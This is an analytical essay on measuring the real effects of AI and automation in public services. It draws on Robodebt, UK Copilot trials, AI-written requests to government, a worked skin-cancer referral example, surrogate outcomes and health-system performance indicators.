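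But some of the inquiry's 57 recommendations would make such a measure harder to ignore. Under these recommendations, an agency that proposes to save money by checking benefit claims should document the assumptions behind the expected saving and give them to the finance department to test. When the government automates decisions, it should explain the process in plain language, let people seek a review, and publish the rules so that independent experts can examine them. An outside expert who had seen the averaging rule could have worked through an example like the one above in a few minutes.

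### Minutes saved in the UK civil service

Most office automation carries much less risk than Robodebt, and governments usually judge it by the time it saves. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. It can draft documents, summarise meetings and answer questions about a user's files. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, equivalent to 13 working days a year.

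The 26-minute figure comes from a survey near the end of the three-month trial. It asked people to estimate how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with options from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers took the middle of each range, counting the highest as 60 minutes.

The survey had no option for people who had lost time. If five users each saved 20 minutes a day and five others each lost 20 minutes correcting mistakes, the true average saving would be zero. But the five who lost time could only choose the lowest option, which counts as 2.5 minutes, so the survey would report an average saving of about 11 minutes. An Australian government trial of Copilot let users report lost time, and up to 7% said Copilot had added time to their work, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*.

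The people who answered the British survey also seem to have been keener users than other licence holders. The response rate was 36%, and 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If non-respondents had saved no time, the average saving would be about nine minutes instead of 26. That assumption is too pessimistic, but the true figure is probably lower than the published one.

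Two of the departments that took part ran their own studies. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) asked people to record in a week-long diary how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed users and a separate group of staff without licences, and adjusted statistically for differences between the two groups in jobs, backgrounds and attitudes to AI.

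| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| People studied | 7,115 users | 300 users with diaries; 11 people observed at work | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| Source of the time estimate | Users' estimate for an average day | Users' estimate for each task | Comparison of users' and non-users' answers |
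| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours per document drafted to a loss of 0.6 hours per scheduling task | 19 minutes a day |
| What happened to the time | Unknown | Some examples, but no robust evidence of higher productivity | More valuable tasks, according to users |

None of the three studies is a randomised trial. The Department for Work and Pensions study has the best comparison, but its Copilot licences went to staff who volunteered or were nominated by colleagues. People who wanted Copilot may already have worked differently in ways the adjustments did not account for. The study's data are also entirely self-reported.

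The Department for Business and Trade made the most careful attempt to count lost time. It counted time spent on a task as a loss if the person did not use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. For example, half an hour spent on a picture that nobody would otherwise have made counted as minus half an hour. This rule reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6 hours. The rule is a little severe, since a summary that nobody would previously have had time to write can still be useful.

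Multiplying each average in the diaries by the number of tasks gives a total saving of about 610 hours for the 300 people, or roughly 25 minutes each per working day. Without the adjustments, the daily saving would have been nearly an hour each. The adjusted figure is close to the 26 minutes in the larger trial, so the two studies nearly agree on how much time users thought they saved.

However, users' estimates may not match their observed performance. The Department for Business and Trade watched small groups do the same tasks with and without Copilot and scored the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised reports in 13 minutes instead of 42, and did it better. They took longer over a data analysis task and did it worse, although diary keepers had reported saving time on such work. They made presentation slides almost eight minutes faster but scored 1.5 out of 5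 for accuracy, compared with 5 for people without Copilot. Judged on time alone, the slides would have counted as a success. Each group had just two or three people, so these results show what can go wrong but are not reliable averages.

### What the saved time achieved

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity. Six colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. But this does not show that productivity stayed the same, because measuring it was not one of the study's main aims and the department collected little data on it. Some users said they had spent more time on policy and strategy, while others had gone to training sessions or taken a walk at lunchtime.

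In the larger trial, the researchers could not find out how people had used their extra time. At the Department for Work and Pensions, users said they had moved to more valuable work, such as planning and delivering projects. Staff in its job centres had no access to Copilot during the trial, so it could have helped benefit claimants only indirectly, through better work at head office, and the study did not measure whether it did.

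Measuring time saved also misses some of Copilot's benefits. A user with a hearing disability told the Department for Business and Trade that meetings had become less tiring because they could look up anything they had missed. A user with dyslexia had become more confident about writing reports. Such changes may be worth paying for even if they save no time.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published a briefing in May 2026 on studies of AI and productivity in the public sector. Tevye Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, reports the briefing's main finding that most studies measure savings in time or cost but not whether services get better or fairer. Many also leave out what a tool will cost over its lifetime and what else the money could have bought.

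In *Measuring up* (2026), Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, adds that surveys often, as in the British trial, have no option for tasks that take longer. AI companies shape much of the research, and few researchers return after a pilot to see what happened. These weaknesses matter because the British government has based its spending plans partly on estimates that AI and digital technology could save as much as £45 billion a year.

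Parker takes an example of what can happen to saved time from the institute's research with social workers, some of whom use AI to transcribe their conversations. The social workers hoped to spend that time with the people they help, but some managers implied that they might have to take on more cases instead. More cases would look like higher productivity at first, but the service could end up less productive than before if the pressure made social workers less careful or drove them out of the profession.

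The briefing does not estimate how much the usual methods exaggerate savings, and it was not meant to judge particular studies. The three British studies tested software from 2024 and early 2025. Current AI assistants can do much more of a civil servant's work, so they may save far more than 26 minutes a day.

### Requests written with AI

People outside government use AI too, to write claims, complaints and other requests. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use the term *agentic flooding* for when AI causes a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a government service. They found 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions, including court claims, objections to property valuations and comments on planning proposals. In most cases, people used a language model to write the text and submitted it themselves.

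Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries for cases in 13 areas of government, such as health, tax and justice. A language model suggested 2,288 services. Language models then gathered and checked information on nearly all of them, and a human reviewer decided which to include. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that requests had changed, and a statement from the government or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. Fewer than one service in 20 met all three conditions.

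The study cannot show how common these surges are or how much of any increase AI caused, as Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge. Only 25 of the cases have figures for the number of requests over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released in 2022. The method probably also misses many cases, because officials can often recognise a letter written by AI but cannot tell whether AI filled in a short online form.

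In 58 of the 84 cases, government officials themselves said AI was involved. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI were not the cause, many officials in different countries would have independently made the same mistake. That argument is reasonable, but the officials may not have reached this view independently. Once newspapers report that AI is overwhelming public offices, officials with a backlog can blame AI instead of their own staffing.

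One of the largest increases was in Germany, where some social courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024. These courts hear disputes about benefits, and they largely blame the increase on claims written with AI. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

UK government departments and agencies received 94,526 freedom of information requests in 2025, up 14% from 83,041 the year before. Tevye Markson (2026) reports in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* that this was the highest number since monitoring began in 2005. The total includes requests written without AI, so it does not measure how much of the rise AI caused.

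The work can also grow faster than the number of requests. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees these requests, says some requests written with AI misquote the law or need clarification before anyone can answer them. If an office receives 14% more requests and each takes 20% longer, its work rises by 37% (1.14 × 1.20 ≈ 1.37). Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, and more numerous in 60%.

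### Valid claims that people did not make before

Extra requests may still be good for the system as a whole. A benefit is meant to reach the people entitled to it, and many of them never apply. They may not know about it, may not understand the form or may not have the energy to deal with the office again. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by mySociety, a British charity that runs websites for contacting public bodies, describes the effort of applying as a way of rationing public services.

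Demand also rose when earlier technology made services easier to request. Schmitz and colleagues cite an app for requesting city services in Boston, which increased reports by 33%. They also say that some governments tolerate obstacles to claiming, or even keep them deliberately, because the obstacles limit the number of claims. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. If AI helped the remaining eligible people to claim, the budget would be too small, even though the benefit would be working as Parliament intended.

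Suppose a court hears 1,000 benefit appeals a year and 300 succeed. With AI, the number of appeals rises by 55%, to 1,550. If the extra 550 are as strong as the others, 165 more people will get money that the benefits office had wrongly refused. If they are all hopeless, nobody gains and the 300 people with good cases wait longer. The caseload is the same either way, so the court needs to know how many of the extra appeals succeed.

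Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that German claimants have become more likely to win. If the share of successful claims stayed the same while the number of claims rose by 55%, the number of successful claims also rose by 55%, so the finding is not necessarily a reason to discourage AI-written claims.

Robodebt is a case where more appeals would have helped. An AI assistant could have explained income averaging to people with false debts and drafted their objections, and more of them might have challenged the notices instead of paying. The benefits office's workload would have surged, but the surge might have exposed the error years earlier.

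### Adding friction or redesigning the service

Governments had responded explicitly in just over half of the 84 cases, usually with small steps such as guidance on using AI. In 14 cases they had made requests harder to submit. For example, the Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and the Australian government has considered bringing back fees for information requests.

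Such friction is quick to introduce, and Schmitz and colleagues expect it to stop most surges, based on how governments coped with earlier ones. But they did not measure whether any of the responses in their cases worked. A fee would probably reduce the number of requests, but that number is another local measure. It would not show whether the fee had deterred people with hopeless claims or people with good claims who could not afford it.

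Some kinds of friction will also stop the wrong people. Fees and compulsory in-person appointments are hardest on people who are poor or ill, while a company that submits thousands of claims for a share of the proceeds can easily pay. A limit on the number of requests per person would affect such a company more, but only if the office could check who was behind each request. It would not prevent a 4,000-page letter, so a limit on length would make more sense in that case.

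The best response to a request depends on what the request is for. One of the three kinds mySociety distinguishes is a request that mainly helps the person who makes it, such as a benefit claim. If an office can't meet all requests of this kind, mySociety wants it to choose openly which ones come first, using criteria that fit the purpose of the service.

Other requests can help people besides the requester. When an office publishes its answer to an information request, the next person with the same question doesn't need to ask, so making such requests easier may create less work than it seems to. mySociety has an interest in this argument because it runs a website that publishes requests and answers, but the reasoning is sound as long as people look for an existing answer first.

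In the third kind, when one person succeeds, another fails. If AI helps both supporters and opponents of a new building send ten times as many letters, the planning office has far more to read and neither side is better off. Officials who judge public feeling by the number of letters will also be misled. mySociety suggests replacing this contest with ways for people to work out a plan together, but it does not describe a place where this has worked.

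Redesigning a service could reduce the work without keeping people out. An office can replace free text with a structured form, fill in what the government already knows, or pay people automatically without waiting for a claim. But such changes often need new laws and cooperation between agencies, and can take years, so an office that is already overwhelmed will probably add friction instead. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend that governments work out now which services are most exposed. They expect these to be complicated services that offer people money, such as tax refunds and court claims.

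In 21 of the cases, governments had started to use AI themselves, for example to sort public comments or detect fake medical certificates. AI could eventually handle routine claims from start to finish, which would let an office approve many more claims without hiring more staff. But an office that judged such a system by the number of claims it closed would have the same problem as Robodebt, because wrong refusals would also count as closed claims. People who were wrongly refused could then use AI to appeal, and the backlog would move from the benefits office to the courts.

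## How to choose measures tied to the goal of the whole service

If a benefits office decides what its service is for before choosing what to measure, it can avoid counting wrong refusals as successes. The procedure below starts with the purpose of the service, whereas hospitals and governments often start with the tool and measure whatever it changes.

1. State the goal of the service and who set it.
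2. Draw the system boundary by listing the people, organisations and period whose gains and losses will count.
3. Write down every step between the tool's output and the goal, including who has to act differently.
4. Find the bottleneck, both now and once the tool is running.
5. Choose one main outcome, a few process measures for the steps in between, and a balancing measure for each group that could lose.
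6. Decide in advance which results would stop the roll-out, and who has the power to stop it.

Researchers who design measures for AI often don't say what result should lead anyone to change a system or withdraw it. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers, and found that the papers gave little guidance on this. Most of the measures described the model or its output, and only about a quarter covered how people interact with that output.

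### A skin-lesion referral tool

Suppose family doctors in one area see 10,000 people a year who are worried about a mark on their skin, and 100 of them have skin cancer. The doctors refer 1,000 people to the local skin clinic, including 80 of those with cancer. The health authority is considering a tool that analyses a photograph of the mark and advises the doctor whether to refer. With the tool, the doctors would refer 1,400 people, including 90 of those with cancer. The clinic has 1,200 appointments a year for these patients and sees them in the order they are referred.

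The tool raises the share of cancers that doctors refer from 80% to 90%, so it succeeds by that measure. But by the end of the first year, the clinic has seen only six in every seven people referred. If those with cancer are spread evenly through the queue, the clinic has seen about 77 of the 90 referred people with cancer (90 × 6/7), three fewer than before, and the other 13 are still waiting.

The health authority could have predicted this by following the procedure. The goal is to treat skin cancer early, and patients, family doctors and the clinic would probably all agree on it. The boundary should include the clinic's other patients, such as people with severe eczema, who would be worse off if the clinic gave their appointments to people in the queue. It should also cover at least two years, because the queue takes time to build up.

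The tool's advice helps only if the doctor refers the patient, the clinic sees them, a biopsy confirms the cancer and treatment follows. Before the tool arrives, the clinic has 200 spare appointments, so the decision to refer limits the service. With the tool, the clinic limits the service because it has 1,200 appointments for 1,400 referrals. Comparing those two figures is enough to find this out without a trial.

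A good main outcome would be the number of people with cancer whom the clinic sees within a month of their visit to the family doctor. The table compares it with other measures, assuming that referrals arrive steadily through the year.

| Measure | Doctors alone | With the tool, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers referred, out of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Share of referred people who have cancer | 8% | 6.4% |
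| Referrals a month (the clinic can see 100) | 83 | 117 |
| Wait for someone referred at the end of the year | A few days | 2 months |
| People with cancer seen during the year | 80 | 77 |
| People with cancer seen within a month | 80 | 45 |

Only the top row shows a result in the tool's favour. The problem would have been visible in the number of referrals in the first month, and in the wait soon afterwards.

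The last two rows differ more in the second year. People referred that year wait two to four months, so none of them is seen within a month. The clinic again sees about 77 people with cancer, which makes the situation look stable if that is the only number measured.

Total delay, another reasonable outcome, gives a different answer at first. Suppose the ten extra people whose cancer the tool catches would otherwise have been diagnosed a year later. The tool then saves them 120 months of delay. In the first year, the average wait at the clinic is one month, which adds 90 months for the 90 people with cancer. The tool therefore reduces total delay, and a one-year evaluation based on this measure would favor using it. In the second year, the average wait is three months, which adds 270 months, far more than the tool saves.

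Total delay also doesn't show which patients are worse off. Most of the extra waiting falls on the 80 people whom doctors would have referred anyway, so their wait needs its own balancing measure. The health authority also needs balancing measures for the clinic's eczema patients and for people without cancer who have a biopsy because of the tool. If the developers trained the tool mostly on photographs of light skin, the authority should compare results by skin tone.

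For the final step, the health authority could decide to pause the roll-out if the wait for the clinic passes two weeks. With these numbers, the wait would pass that limit before the end of the third month, when the queue is still short enough to clear.

### Ranking by risk or adding appointments

The tool might still be worth having if the clinic made changes, such as seeing the people at highest risk first or adding 200 appointments.

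| Arrangement | Appointments a year | Cancers referred | Cancers seen in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 1,200 | 80 | 80 |
| Tool, order of arrival | 1,200 | 90 | 77 |
| Tool, highest risk first | 1,200 | 90 | 88 |
| Tool, order of arrival, 200 more appointments | 1,400 | 90 | 90 |

The figure of 88 assumes that two of the 200 people whom the clinic ranks lowest and does not reach have cancer. The ranking doesn't have to be that good to help. A random order would put about 13 people with cancer in the last 200, and any ranking that puts fewer than ten there does better than doctors alone.

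But people at the bottom of the list may never be seen if newcomers at higher risk keep going ahead of them. The clinic could set a maximum wait, or family doctors could photograph the mark again after three months and the patient could be ranked again. A second photograph makes the ranking more accurate but delays treatment for anyone who does have cancer. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) describes this trade-off between gathering more information and helping those who already seem to be in need.

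Adding exactly 200 appointments would leave the clinic with no spare capacity, so random variation would still make the queue grow. Providing 1,450 appointments would bring the average time down to about a week, by the queue formula from the clinic example (1 / (1,450 − 1,400) years). The clinic would also see 390 more people without cancer each year, or 39 for each additional cancer.

Adding appointments without the tool would achieve nothing, because the clinic already has 200 unused. The theory that more screening usually does more good than better prediction assumes that the agency is already using all its places. But family doctors could fill some of the unused appointments without AI by referring more of the people they are unsure about. Nobody knows how many cancers that would find, but it would cost little to try, and the health authority should compare the tool with this option as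 well as with doing nothing.

The health authority has to pay for the 250 extra appointments every year, whereas much of the cost of setting up a ranking system comes at the start. This difference could easily determine which option is cheaper, but Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues leave it to future work.

### Benefit under limited capacity

The people at highest risk of cancer aren't always those who would gain most from an early appointment. Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, treats health care as a problem of allocating scarce resources:

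maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ E[u(pᵢ, rⱼ)], subject to Σᵢ πᵢⱼ ≤ Cⱼ for every resource j

Here πᵢⱼ is 1 if patient i receives resource j and 0 if not, and Cⱼ is the amount of that resource available. The utility u(pᵢ, rⱼ) is how much better the patient's health will be with the resource than without it. E means the expected value, since nobody knows that difference in advance. If appointments are the only scarce resource, the solution is to rank patients by expected gain and give appointments to those with the highest until they run out.

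Suppose one patient has a 20% chance of a slow-growing cancer, and someone with that cancer would lose 0.1 units of health from a three-month delay. Another has a 5% chance of a fast-growing cancer, where the same delay would mean losing 4 units. Seeing the first patient promptly saves an average of 0.02 units of health (0.20 × 0.1), and seeing the second promptly saves 0.2 (0.05 × 4). The second patient should go first, despite being a quarter as likely to have cancer.

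Ferzana used a computer simulation with 500 emergency patients, 50 scan appointments and 30 monitored beds to compare two rules for allocating the scans and beds. One, a common rule, gave them to patients whose predicted risk was above a fixed level until none were left. The other chose patients by expected gain and produced 18% to 25% more total benefit, although the predictions were equally accurate under both rules. The advantage grew as scans and beds became scarcer.

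These percentages are a poor guide to what a hospital would gain. Ferzana scored both rules on the kind of benefit that only one was designed to maximise, and used invented patients whose risks came from known distributions. A real clinic has to estimate how much each person would gain, and may get it wrong. But the principle also holds in the skin clinic, where taking people in order of risk instead of arrival raises the number of cancers seen from 77 to 88 with the same tool and number of appointments.

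Ferzana proposes judging a tool by an *allocation efficiency ratio*, the benefit a service achieves divided by the most it could achieve with perfect information. If every cancer counts equally, the most the skin clinic could achieve is to see all 100 cancers. Its ratio is 80% with doctors alone, 77% with the tool when patients are seen in order of arrival, and 88% when they are ranked. Unlike accuracy, this measure falls when a tool sends the clinic more people than it can see.

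Better estimates help little when the clinic can see everyone promptly, because they don't change who gets an appointment. Ferzana argues that they help more when places are scarce, and Perdomo finds that adding places does far more good than better prediction when resources are tight. These claims are compatible because Ferzana compares two ways of using the same places, while Perdomo compares better predictions with more places. A clinic that is short of appointments may have good reason both to rank its patients and to ask for more staff.

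### How to test a surrogate

The health authority wants an early sign of whether the tool is working, but the number of people with cancer referred would be misleading. With the tool, doctors refer ten more people with cancer, but the clinic sees three fewer. Statisticians call such a reversal the *surrogate paradox*. The number referred seems to be a good sign because the clinic saw everyone the doctors referred before the tool arrived.

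In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do to avoid this. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogate must therefore capture the treatment's whole effect, so that once you know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing whether they were treated should tell you nothing more about their outcome.

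Referral fails this test. For someone with cancer whom the doctor has referred, the tool lowers the chance of being seen within the year from almost certain to six in seven.

Prentice's condition is hard to check. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* says that single trials tend to lack the statistical power to test it, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls his criteria "of limited usefulness in practice". Researchers can instead pool many trials of similar treatments and check whether the trials with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. Polyp-detection software has no such evidence, because the link between adenoma detection and cancer comes from comparing endoscopists.

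A single surrogate rarely captures everything, so economists have developed a way to combine several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use two sets of data. One is an experiment that measures a programme's effect on short-term results. The other is a set of records that shows how the same short-term results relate to the long-term outcome. In the simplest version,

predicted long-term effect = γ₁τ₁ + γ₂τ₂ + …

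where each τ is the programme's effect on one short-term result, and each γ is how much the long-term outcome changes with that result in the records. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each point in reading with one 0.3 points higher, the predicted effect on graduation is 2.6 percentage points (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3).

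The prediction is correct under three assumptions. The people with and without the programme must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The short-term results together must capture the programme's whole effect on the outcome, as Prentice required. The link between those results and the outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the records. For the skin tool, an index that included the wait for an appointment would be much better than one based on referrals alone.

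Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. The programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set the long-term results aside and predicted them from the first 18 months, using records of 13,725 people in three other places. The prediction was close to the measured effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

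This was a fairly easy test. The long-term outcome was average employment over all nine years, including the 18 months used to predict it. Early employment is also the same kind of measure as later employment, whereas a referral is very different from survival. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have worked for many similar programmes, so that researchers don't have to rely on a single success.

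An index based on the records can also overstate the benefit of early appointments, because people who look after their health may both see a doctor sooner and live longer for other reasons. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) present methods intended to correct this bias.

### What online companies have learned about surrogates

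Online companies have tested short-term surrogates for long-term results far more often than hospitals have, because they run thousands of experiments a year and can leave a few running. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that a change rarely has a good short-term effect and a bad long-term one, or the reverse. It was often hard to make a better prediction than that the short-term effect on a measure would last.

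Reversals did occur with some kinds of changes, such as those affecting content quality. When YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos, the time people spent watching fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook had a similar result over a year when it sent people only the most relevant notifications.

A measure can lead to the same decision as longer-term data in most tests and still miss many beneficial changes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared decisions at Netflix based on a surrogate index with decisions based on two months of data. They agreed about 95% of the time, but agreement was easy because most of the tests had no clear effect. The index identified only 65% of the changes that were clearly beneficial after two months, and 79% of the changes it identified as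 beneficial were beneficial in the two-month data.

Workshop participants also said that a surrogate generally works only for the kind of change it was tested on. For example, past experiments might show that people who are active after seven days are still active after 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise the number active at day seven without making anyone more likely to stay. A hospital that had validated a surrogate for one type of AI would need to check it again for another.

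These findings may not apply to hospitals. The experts were mostly describing their own companies, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that little systematic public evidence shows that reversals are rare. Companies also tend to stop experiments that go badly, so they know less about how harmful changes develop. Finally, patients compete for the same appointments, whereas one person watching a film does not usually make another wait. Reversals like the one at the skin clinic may therefore be more common in health care.

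The experts concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, but that even a few such experiments are very useful for checking surrogates. A health service could follow patients for years in a small number of trials, then use the surrogates that predicted the long-term results to judge similar tools more quickly.

### Justifying the choice of a measure

Even a valid surrogate is useful only if it stands for the right outcome. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue in *Measuring the right thing* that anyone assessing an AI system has to justify their measures as well as calculate them correctly. Navigation apps, for instance, find the fastest route for each driver. But by sending drivers through side streets, they increased the average journey time and put much more traffic on residential roads, and it took years for anyone to deal with the problem.

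Even if every available measure is reported, someone has to decide which results are acceptable, because measures of fairness often conflict. For example, a bank could aim to lend to the same share of each group, or to make the same share of mistakes in each. In simulations that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite, lending to the same share of each group sometimes left a disadvantaged group worse off, because more of its members got loans they could not repay.

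Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest moving from a broad value to a measure in two steps. You first decide what the value means in this setting and why it matters there, then look for a number that measures it. Suppose the health authority wants the skin tool to be fair, and skin cancer is three times as common in one group as in another. If fairness means that everyone has the same chance of a referral, the measure would be each group's referral rate, but making the rates equal would miss many people with cancer in the group where it is more common. If fairness means that people with cancer have the same chance of early treatment whatever their group, the measure would be the share of each group's cancers that the clinic sees within a month. The second meaning fits the clinic's purpose better.

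This method makes people give reasons, but it doesn't guarantee they will agree. Someone could accept every step and still think a month is too long, or that the eczema patients matter more than the health authority thinks, so the result depends on who takes part.

### Who chooses the measures

The World Economic Forum's *Meaningful Outcomes Determine the Winners of the Health AI Race* (2026), a white paper written with researchers at LSE, a London university, argues that the wrong people usually decide what counts as value. It uses the term *value inversion* for when those furthest from the consequences of AI have the most say. LSE adds that the best-proven benefits are those closest to the technology, such as time saved and billing codes captured, while effects on patients' health remain largely unmeasured. It also says that officials at more senior levels require less evidence when deciding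 to adopt AI.

That last claim rests on interviews with experts rather than a count of decisions. It fits Robodebt, where pressure for savings came from ministers. But NICE, a national body, approved polyp-detection software only on condition that the makers collect more evidence about cancers. A senior official with good advisers may ask harder questions than a department that finds a product appealing.

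The white paper recommends identifying outcomes with patients and front-line staff, then enforcing them from the top down through purchasing and accountability. Staff often know what the existing measures leave out. In San Francisco, call centres that helped people with food, medical and home care benefits measured how quickly staff answered, how long each call took and how many calls they handled. The Centre for Public Impact's *A government practitioner’s guide to better success metrics* reports that staff asked why nobody measured whether callers had been helped, or how often they had to call again about the same problem. Those two measures are much closer to the purpose of the service, and repeat calls should be easy to count.

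But patients and staff don't always want the same thing. Family doctors might welcome a tool that makes them feel safer about their decisions, while the clinic's nurses would prefer fewer referrals. People with missed cancers are unlikely to take part in the discussion, because they don't yet know they have cancer. The health authority would need someone to speak for them, such as patients who were diagnosed late.

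The white paper also recommends that developers help define outcomes, and its contributors include people from Google DeepMind, Roche Diagnostics and Philips. Developers know what their products can record, but they benefit if the agreed outcomes are ones their products already improve. It would be safer to let them comment on whether an outcome is practical to measure and leave the choice to people who don't sell the tool.

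The white paper argues that the standard of evidence for a tool should depend on what care people would get without it. LSE says that roughly 300 million people in parts of Indonesia have about 1,000 psychiatrists between them, so for many the alternative to AI is no care at all. A tool could then be worth using there on weaker evidence than a well-staffed hospital would need. The case would be stronger for a tool that treats people itself than for one that only refers them to specialists, which would be of little use because it would send even more patients to the few specialists available.

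### Slow and uncertain outcomes

System measures can come too late or vary too much to guide decisions, as the skin clinic shows. Even if nothing changed, the number of people with cancer seen each year would commonly vary by about nine in either direction, so nobody could detect a fall from 80 to 77. Deaths from skin cancer would be rarer and take years to occur.

A well-chosen system measure can be much clearer than a poor one. For example, a fall from 80 to 45 in the number of people seen within a month would be hard to miss. Process measures are even clearer, and a rise from 83 to 117 referrals a month would stand out almost at once. It would be a mistake to wait for the outcome when the queue already shows whether the service is getting better or worse.

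It can also be hard to tell whether the tool caused a longer wait, since the wait might have grown because a skin specialist left. The list of steps helps here. If the tool caused the delay, referrals should have risen first, and only from practices that have the tool. If referrals are steady and the clinic is seeing fewer people a week, staffing is the more likely cause. The health authority would still need a comparison group to judge effects on survival.

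The problem is harder when a tool has a small effect on an outcome with many causes. A program that saves each doctor ten minutes a day may never produce a detectable change in patients' health. If the program is cheap and balancing measures show no harm, a hospital can reasonably buy it for the time it saves, but shouldn't tell patients that it will improve their health.

### Side effects of performance measurement in Italy

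System measures can be manipulated too, and a health service can have too many of them. *The Consequences of Performance Measurement Systems in Multilevel Governance Health Systems* (Rotondo, Giovanelli and colleagues, 2026) examines how Italy measures its health service. The national government assesses the regions with 88 indicators and compares hospitals using about 200. Regions then set their own targets for hospitals, and hospitals set targets for their departments. None of this is specific to AI, but AI tools would join the same system.

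Goals changed between the national level and the regions and departments. The national systems focus on health care and fairness, but 16 of the 21 regions and autonomous provinces gave more weight to administrative and financial measures when assessing their organisations. On average, these measures made up 62% of the weight. A head physician said management had given the department ten objectives for the year, none of which concerned its services to patients.

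One hospital director counted 600 indicators for a single organisation. Another said the region wanted more activity, shorter waiting lists and fewer drug prescriptions, and considered these goals impossible to reconcile. Some department heads told their directors they would meet the targets only in return for more resources. Managers sometimes altered their staff's assessments to avoid conflict.

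Rotondo and colleagues report finding 19 of 20 side effects known from other research, although they describe two of the 19 as virtually non-existent in Italy. The evidence comes from 13 interviews and four focus groups, with 120 professionals in total. It shows that these problems occur, but not how often they occur or whether they harmed patients.

Measurement also had benefits. Directors compared their hospitals with others to look for better ways of working. One said that head physicians used to threaten to shut down services unless they got more staff, and that objective data made it possible to check such claims. Without measures, a health service would still have conflicts over resources, but would settle them by seniority and persistence.

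The Italian experience supports choosing only a few measures and checking that each level's targets serve the same goal. Rotondo and colleagues' ten recommendations include more discussion between levels, faster data and a place for patients' views, which neither the national nor the regional systems adequately consider. Even then, people will find ways to meet a target without serving its purpose. If the skin clinic had to see everyone within a month of referral, it could return referrals to the family doctor as incomplete and restart the count. Counting from the patient's first visit to the family doctor would stop this from working, and regularly checking a few patient records would help to catch other tricks.

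### The proposed AI Productivity Index

In *The economic imperative for an AI Productivity Index in healthcare*, Al-Ajlouni and Njei (2026) propose a standard assessment that brings together the effects of a health care tool across five domains. The right-hand column below applies the domains to the skin tool.

| Domain | What it could include for the skin tool |
|---|---|
| Clinical workflow efficiency | Length of the family doctor's appointment, time to a decision |
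| Integration and implementation burden | Price, training, technical faults |
| Clinician cognitive burden and adoption | How often doctors overrule the tool, time spent checking its advice |
| Downstream resource utilisation | 400 more referrals a year, extra biopsies |
| Equity and access impact | Differences between groups in accuracy, waiting times and access |

The index is considerably better than measuring accuracy alone. The 400 extra referrals would appear under downstream resources. Most of the other measures are available within weeks, so the index largely avoids the objection that outcomes are slow to measure. Al-Ajlouni and Njei want hospitals to use the index before buying a tool, in the early months of use, and when deciding whether to keep it.

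The index's main gap is that no domain covers patients' health. Al-Ajlouni and Njei left this out deliberately because they intend the index to complement clinical and safety assessments, but using separate assessments can miss the most important differences between services. The skin clinic receives 1,400 referrals and sees 1,200 people whether it takes them by risk or in order of arrival. Under one arrangement, it sees 11 more people with cancer, but the two would look much the same on the index. A clinical assessment of the tool's accuracy would not distinguish them either.

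The index also has no weights yet. Suppose the skin tool scores +2 for workflow, −1 for implementation, +1 for the burden on clinicians, −2 for downstream resources and 0 for equity, for a total of 0. Doubling the weight on workflow raises the total to +2, and doubling the weight on downstream resources lowers it to −2. The people who set the weights would decide whether the tool passes, and a reader who saw only the total would not know that the clinic was overloaded.

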